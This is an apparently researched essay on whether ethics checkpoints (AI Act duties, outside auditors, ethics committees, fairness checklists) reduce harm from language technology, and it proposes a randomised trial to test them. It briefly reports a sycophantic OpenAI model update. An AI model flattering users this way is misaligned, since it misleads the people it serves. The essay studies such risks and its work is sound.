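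A company that sells a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The company must carry out a conformity assessment before selling the system to show that it meets these requirements, and must monitor it in use afterwards. In principle this is a strong checkpoint, because the requirements are legally enforceable and apply both before and after release. Its independence is weaker, because the company does the assessment itself for most high-risk uses, including hiring.

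The high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, but an amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that lawmakers wanted the technical standards to be ready first. It is fair to give companies a standard before punishing them for failing to meet it, but job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection.

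The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. To compare error rates by ethnicity, a company needs data on people's ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts the use of such data. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment widens the legal basis for using it to detect bias. This could help with the problem of missing data that Gerchick and colleagues found in New York, but only if applicants are willing to provide the data.

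Other parts of the Act kept their original date. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Tech Jacks Solutions lists this among the duties the amendment would not delay. A similar rule would have protected the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, but such a rule does much less for a teenager who confides in a chatbot she knows is a machine.

### Outside auditors for American companies

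The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments for the largest AI developers. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the latest set, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

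Outside auditors could bring some of the independence that Meta's review of its chatbot rules lacked. They might also ask why a company has no test for a risk its staff have been discussing, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI. But auditors have a reason not to upset a company that chooses and pays them. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and the law deals with it partly by making them liable for bad work.

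According to the same Reuters report, minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The first auditors may therefore agree on the scope of their work before those standards are settled. Even after hiring an auditor, a company can release a model despite a critical report, unless it has also agreed to wait for the auditor's approval.

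## Whether checkpoints reduce harm

The auditors that six American AI companies have agreed to hire will protect people only if several other things go right, and the same is true of ethics committees and conference reviewers. The argument that checkpoints reduce harm has five premises:

1. Someone could foresee the problem from the evidence available at the checkpoint.
2. The people at the checkpoint notice it.
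3. They have the authority to do something about it, and they use it.
4. The team changes the work itself, rather than just its description of the work, and nobody else carries out the original plan.
5. The change reduces harm.

The argument that checkpoints reduce harm depends on five premises, so small weaknesses in each add up quickly. If each premise held for 70% of the serious problems for which the earlier ones held, a checkpoint would prevent only about 17% of serious problems (0.7 to the fifth power). To prevent half, each premise would have to hold about 87% of the time.

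A checkpoint can also work by deterrence. A researcher who expects a committee to ask about annotators' pay may raise their pay before she applies, so the committee prevents underpayment without having to notice it. But researchers will probably stop worrying about a committee that never notices problems or never acts on them, so deterrence also depends on the committee doing both reasonably often.

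### Could anyone have known?

Warnings preceded several well-known failures, including the speech recognisers' errors on African American English and OpenAI's sycophantic update. But people investigate these cases because something went wrong. Afterwards it is easy to find the one correct warning, while people forget other warnings about harms that never happened.

A fair test would be to take a random sample of finished projects, show reviewers only what the teams knew at the start, and count how many of the later problems the reviewers predicted. Nobody appears to have done this in NLP.

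In one evaluation, experts barely agreed on how likely or severe possible AI harms were. *Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that shows developers how an AI feature they are building might hurt people. To evaluate it, seven people with experience in responsible AI rated 989 possible harms that developers had listed, with three people rating each one. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If specialists agree this little about which harms are likely, a committee's predictions will depend heavily on who is on it.

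This is much less of a problem for wrongs already in the plan. A committee can see that a team will pay its annotators $2 an hour or deceive the people it studies without having to predict anything.

### Do people notice more when prompted?

The *Farsight* study tested whether using an aid helps people identify more harms afterwards without it. First, 42 Google employees listed the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered software that detects toxic text, using either the full Farsight tool, a simpler version of it, or a guide based on existing resources, including Microsoft's. The aids were assigned at random, subject to the employees' schedules. Finally, the employees listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Those who had used the full tool listed 2.4 more harms than at the start, those who had used the simpler version listed 3.0 more,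 and those who had used the guide listed slightly fewer.

The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't change, although the raters agreed so little that their scores could hardly have shown a moderate change in quality. A longer list of equally serious harms is still an improvement. Interviews suggest that the tools also changed how people thought. Most participants began by considering technical faults, and one began by considering how to protect the company. Many later considered who would use the feature and for what.

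People who volunteer for ethics studies may already care about ethics. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI means responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to recruit people who didn't. They advertised a study of model evaluation in general and screened out people with a strong interest in ethics. The 29 participants looked for possible harms in their own projects, first unaided and then after reading two invented stories about such harms. The stories were either plain or vivid, assigned at random. In one vivid story, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps the one disabled employee who depends on it.

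| On the second task, average per person | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| New kinds of harm found | 0.3 | 1.4 |

These are large effects for an intervention that takes so little effort. However, a researcher was watching, and Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that extra time can be a sign of confusion. Some of the stories were also too dramatic to seem relevant. Such stories might draw attention to rare accidents and away from dull, common problems such as a missing licence.

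The timing of a checkpoint may also matter. According to *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (2026), participants who saw cards describing harms within the first ten minutes revised their ideas for AI products substantially more than those who saw them later. Eleven of the 12 participants thought of specific design features only after using the toolkit's cards on how to achieve and protect their values. The small sample makes this only weak evidence, but it fits the view that people find it easier to consider ethics before they are attached to a plan.

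All these studies measured what people think of in about an hour, with help. Actual reviewers have a mixed record. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review often raised risks that applicants had missed, but most papers flagged at ACL conferences turn out not to need an ethics review. Nobody knows how many problems reviewers miss.

### Who can say no?

Many tools for ethical design are built on the assumption that the developers using them can change the product. Wong (2025) argues in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that developers often can't, because managers with other incentives, usually financial, make the decisions.

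In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Madaio, Stark and colleagues interviewed 14 people about how their teams dealt with unfairness, then held workshops in which practitioners revised a draft checklist. In all, 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies took part, and ten of these practitioners worked on NLP. Most work on fairness depended on a few committed individuals, and teams discovered problems by chance. Some practitioners feared that speaking up would damage their careers. One said there was "no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", which left them to be the "annoying squeaky wheel".

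Practitioners hoped that a checklist would make raising a problem part of the job, as they had seen happen with accessibility for disabled users. One recalled that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, which now "definitely block shipping". Practitioners also warned that a checklist would achieve little unless managers supported it and it fitted teams' existing work. The final checklist asks teams to discuss possible harms at six stages. It sets no numerical limits, partly because people would find ways to meet them without making anything fairer.

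Madaio and colleagues didn't test whether the checklist changed any product. They recruited largely through contacts and mailing lists, so the participants were probably more interested in fairness than most of their colleagues. General checklists also need adapting, and *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, examines how practitioners do this.

More recent interviews suggest the pressures remain. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out tasks by themselves. IBM had an AI ethics board at the time, though the study didn't assess how well it covered agents. The developers worried most about risks to the product, such as errors and lost customers, and less about users' privacy or people losing their jobs. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work involved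 when asked what got in the way of reducing risks, and 15 said part of the problem belonged to another team or fell outside their role. One considered anything beyond the technical side "basically the organization's responsibility".

If developers think the organisation is responsible, and the organisation relies on developers to report problems, nobody may act. A checkpoint fixes this by naming someone who must decide. The interviews suggest that the law gives this person leverage, since 11 developers ranked risks partly by the legal consequences of ignoring them.

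Authority only helps if people use it, and a code of ethics may not persuade them to. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested the ACM code that the ACL later adopted. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just become lead developer at a new company. A random half learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, in 11 situations taken mostly from real dilemmas.

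The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars pass emissions tests that they would otherwise have failed. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) were willing to write software to evade the test, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who had not. Yet 100 of the 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

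The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the Volkswagen question runs from 13 percentage points fewer people cheating to 24 points more. The study also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics, rather than with nothing, and measured what people said they would do. Still, it would take better evidence than this to show that reading a code changes behaviour.

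McNamara and colleagues noticed a more promising pattern among the 19 students who mentioned the real Volkswagen scandal when asked about news stories. None of them would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44 students. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so knowing the story may not be the reason, but the result fits with Nahar and colleagues' finding that a vivid example holds people's attention.

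Conferences can reject papers on ethical grounds, and their published counts show that they occasionally do. Zurich's committee had no power to reject the Reddit experiment. There are no comparable counts of how often companies' internal reviewers stop a language system.

### Changed work or changed paperwork?

Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a company that wanted its staff to take ethics more seriously. Its governance team had written templates, training modules and instructions, but data scientists mostly ignored them. One data scientist filled in the part of a template about where her data came from because it helped with her immediate task, but she skipped the questions on fairness. One team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had followed the process.

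An ethics document written after the research is finished may be accurate, but it can't have influenced the work. Many authors gave empty or contradictory answers on the EMNLP 2025 checklists, which raises the same doubt about whether the forms influenced the research. These answers are signs of carelessness with the form, though, and an author who filled it in carelessly may still have treated her annotators well.

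The best evidence that review changes language technology projects comes from Stanford, where a few researchers could name a specific change they had made after the Ethics and Society Review. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from interviews with people who had just received a grant.

Developers in Lee and colleagues' study made changes to reduce risks. One team's agent had to ask for confirmation before deleting anything, and another team replaced a flexible agent with a fixed sequence of steps. These changes made the systems safer partly by making them less capable, so developers were reluctant to make more. The developers also lacked reliable ways to test whether the safeguards worked.

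Even if a team drops a harmful project, someone else may take it on. Wong describes Francine, a designer at a large software company, who learned with some of her coworkers that a client asking for technical help was involved in harming migrant families at a border. Francine and a colleague drafted a letter objecting to the work, and the matter reached senior management. One executive replied, in effect, "do your job". The company then hired an outside contractor to help the client, which spared Francine the work but left the migrants no safer.

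A single story can't show how common this is, but the same thing could easily happen to a rejected paper or grant proposal. A conference that counts only its own papers would then record a success.

### Evidence from operating theatres

No study has measured whether ethics checkpoints in NLP reduce harm. There is much better evidence on whether checkpoints reduce harm in surgery, because hospitals record patient deaths.

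The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which staff go through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports that deaths fell by almost half after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist.

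Many health systems then adopted the checklist, and Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations in the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists and found no significant improvement.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 study | Ontario, 2014 study |
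| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Patients with complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

The confidence interval for the Ontario result runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. The checklist could still have a worthwhile benefit, but the result is not compatible with it halving deaths.

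The first study probably overstated the effect, which would be part of the explanation. It had no comparison group, so the improvement may also reflect other changes at the hospitals or the extra care people take when researchers are watching. Ontario's patients were also at lower risk to begin with, which left fewer deaths to prevent.

The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably also matters. In the first study, local teams trained the staff and worked with the researchers to correct weaknesses. Hospitals in Ontario reported using the checklist in over 90% of operations, but a nurse can tick all 19 boxes without the surgeon listening. Madaio and colleagues describe a similar problem at airlines. Research prompted by crashes in the 1980s found that pilots skipped or combined items that seemed redundant, often on lists that manufacturers had written without knowing how a particular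 airline worked.

A randomised trial suggests that the World Health Organization's surgical checklist can reduce complications. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced it to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but that drop could have been due to chance.

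An organisation that makes an ethics checklist compulsory and then counts completed forms should therefore expect a result closer to Ontario's. Even a well-run ethics checklist may be less effective than a surgical one, because giving an antibiotic at the right time is known to prevent infections, whereas nobody knows how much harm a paragraph about risks prevents. Madaio and colleagues think structural engineering is a better comparison, since its checklists make sure the right people have met to discuss risks that nobody could list in advance. There is little research on whether those checklists work.

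### Evidence on ethics committees

Research ethics committees are the closest thing to an established ethics checkpoint, and institutions have relied on them for half a century. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covers 43 studies of American committees. The studies showed that committees varied widely in how they worked and what they decided, but did not establish how well committees protect research participants.

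It is hard to tell whether review committees reduce harm, partly because almost every American medical study on people has to go through one, which leaves no similar group of unreviewed studies for comparison. Comparing today's research with that of the 1960s doesn't help much either, because the scandals that led to committees also changed the law and what doctors considered acceptable.

A committee that refuses to let researchers deceive patients has prevented a wrong, even if no one would have been hurt. But people who want to extend committee review to more NLP research can't cite medicine as proof that it reduces harm. In NLP, it is still possible to compare reviewed projects with unreviewed ones, because so many have had no such review.

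### Delay, lost projects and false comfort

Delay is the most obvious drawback, particularly for companies. One practitioner told Madaio and colleagues that competitors released something new every week and that a company spending three years on a product would die. Proponents can reply that most projects need only a brief review. A company can also do much of the checking while other work continues, and teams already stop for security and privacy reviews.

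Useful projects that people abandon out of caution are harder to count. *Farsight* contains an invented example meant to show the tool at its best. Rosa, the only English teacher at a poorly funded school in Vietnam, can't keep up with marking essays, so she starts building software to give her students feedback. The tool warns her that the students may miss personal feedback from a teacher. She decides that the possible harms outweigh the convenience and stops building the software.

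Rosa's choice wasn't obviously right. She has too many students to give them all much personal feedback, so without the software some may get none. She could have tried it on a few essays and checked its comments herself. A tool that lists only harms encourages people to overlook this kind of loss, and so does a committee that gets blamed for approving bad projects but never for blocking good ones. Reviewers should therefore have to consider who loses if a project doesn't go ahead.

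A checkpoint can also make people less careful. If a manager believes that the ethics board has dealt with fairness, she may stop thinking about it. One practitioner remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and thought they were safe: "And they were not good." Reviewers can counter this by stating exactly what they examined. A statement such as "We tested this version on these four dialects" is much less likely to mislead than "approved".

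"Ethics washing" is the deliberate version of this. Madaio and colleagues use the term for a professed commitment to ethics that no concrete action supports. A company might announce an ethics board, give it no power and cite it whenever someone complains. This could be worse than having no board if it persuades customers to trust a dangerous product or lawmakers to drop a regulation.

Without internal review, ethics work depends on individual employees who keep raising concerns. One of Madaio and colleagues' participants explained that when a team is busy, tasks outside the official process are the first to be dropped. Making fake review easier to recognise is therefore a better response to ethics washing than giving up on internal review, as critics sometimes suggest. A company could publish how many projects its board has examined, changed and stopped, and let an outsider inspect a sample.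 Hundreds of approvals without any changes would suggest that the board is for show, unless the projects were unusually good.

### How to find out

A randomised trial could largely settle whether checkpoints reduce harm. Universities, funders and companies would together enrol research groups that build language systems and randomly assign each group to one of two arms. Both arms would keep the reviews already required by law and by their institutions. In one arm, a board with the power to stop or change projects would also review each project before data collection and again before release. Assigning whole groups prevents colleagues from passing on the board's advice to projects in the other arm. It also allows researchers to measure whether the prospect of board review deters harmful projects.

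Suppose 4% of projects normally have a serious problem, and the board is supposed to cut this to 2%. The standard formula gives the number of projects needed in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.02, n is about 1,140 projects per arm, or 2,280 in total. The expected number of serious problems is roughly 46 in one arm and 23 in the other. Projects from the same research group tend to share faults, so the trial would need more projects. With five projects per group and a modest correlation between them (0.05), n rises by 20% to about 1,370 per arm.

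This is far more than the 160 or so proposals Stanford reviewed in its first few years, but the field is large enough, since Jinnath and Zhao collected checklists for 3,214 papers from one conference. Enrolment would be difficult because the organisers would have to enrol projects at the planning stage, before anyone knows which will become papers.

The assumption that checkpoints would halve serious problems is also optimistic, because each of the five premises would have to hold about 87% of the time. If each held 70% of the time, the rate of serious problems would fall only from 4% to about 3.3%, and the trial would need around 12,000 projects per arm. A smaller trial that found no effect would therefore rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

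The organisers should define a serious problem before the trial starts. The list might include studying people without valid consent or a proper waiver, publishing data that identifies someone, breaking a data agreement, paying annotators less than the local minimum wage, and releasing a system that causes documented injury or loss. Most of these are facts that someone can check, so raters should agree on them much more than the *Farsight* raters did when they predicted how likely a harm was.

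Two assessors who don't know which arm a project was in would separately judge whether it caused harm, and a third would settle disagreements. Investigators would have to inspect the released data, ask annotators what they earned, and look for complaints for perhaps two years after release. The paper alone wouldn't be enough, because teams that have been through review may simply have learned to write better ethics sections. Investigators would also have to search equally hard in both arms, because otherwise the board's own records would reveal more problems in the projects it reviewed and make review look harmful.

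When problems are rare, assessors' errors can greatly increase the number of projects a trial needs. If assessors caught 80% of the real problems but wrongly reported problems in 2% of sound projects, the trial would need about 2,700 projects per arm instead of 1,140. A second check of every reported problem would therefore be worth paying for.

The analysis should include every project that entered the trial, even if the team abandoned it or moved it to another institution or contractor. Investigators would follow the projects that moved and count their problems against the arm they started in. Abandoned projects can't mistreat annotators, so a board could score well by discouraging teams from continuing. To detect this, assessors would also read the original plans of abandoned projects, mixed with plans that went ahead, and judge which ones a reasonable board should have allowed.

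Catapang's proposed test of release gates covers only the early premises. A trial like this one could cover the whole argument by recording, for each serious problem, whether the board noticed it, what the board required and what the team then did. If the board made no difference, the records would show whether it had missed the problems, failed to act on them, or asked for changes that didn't help.
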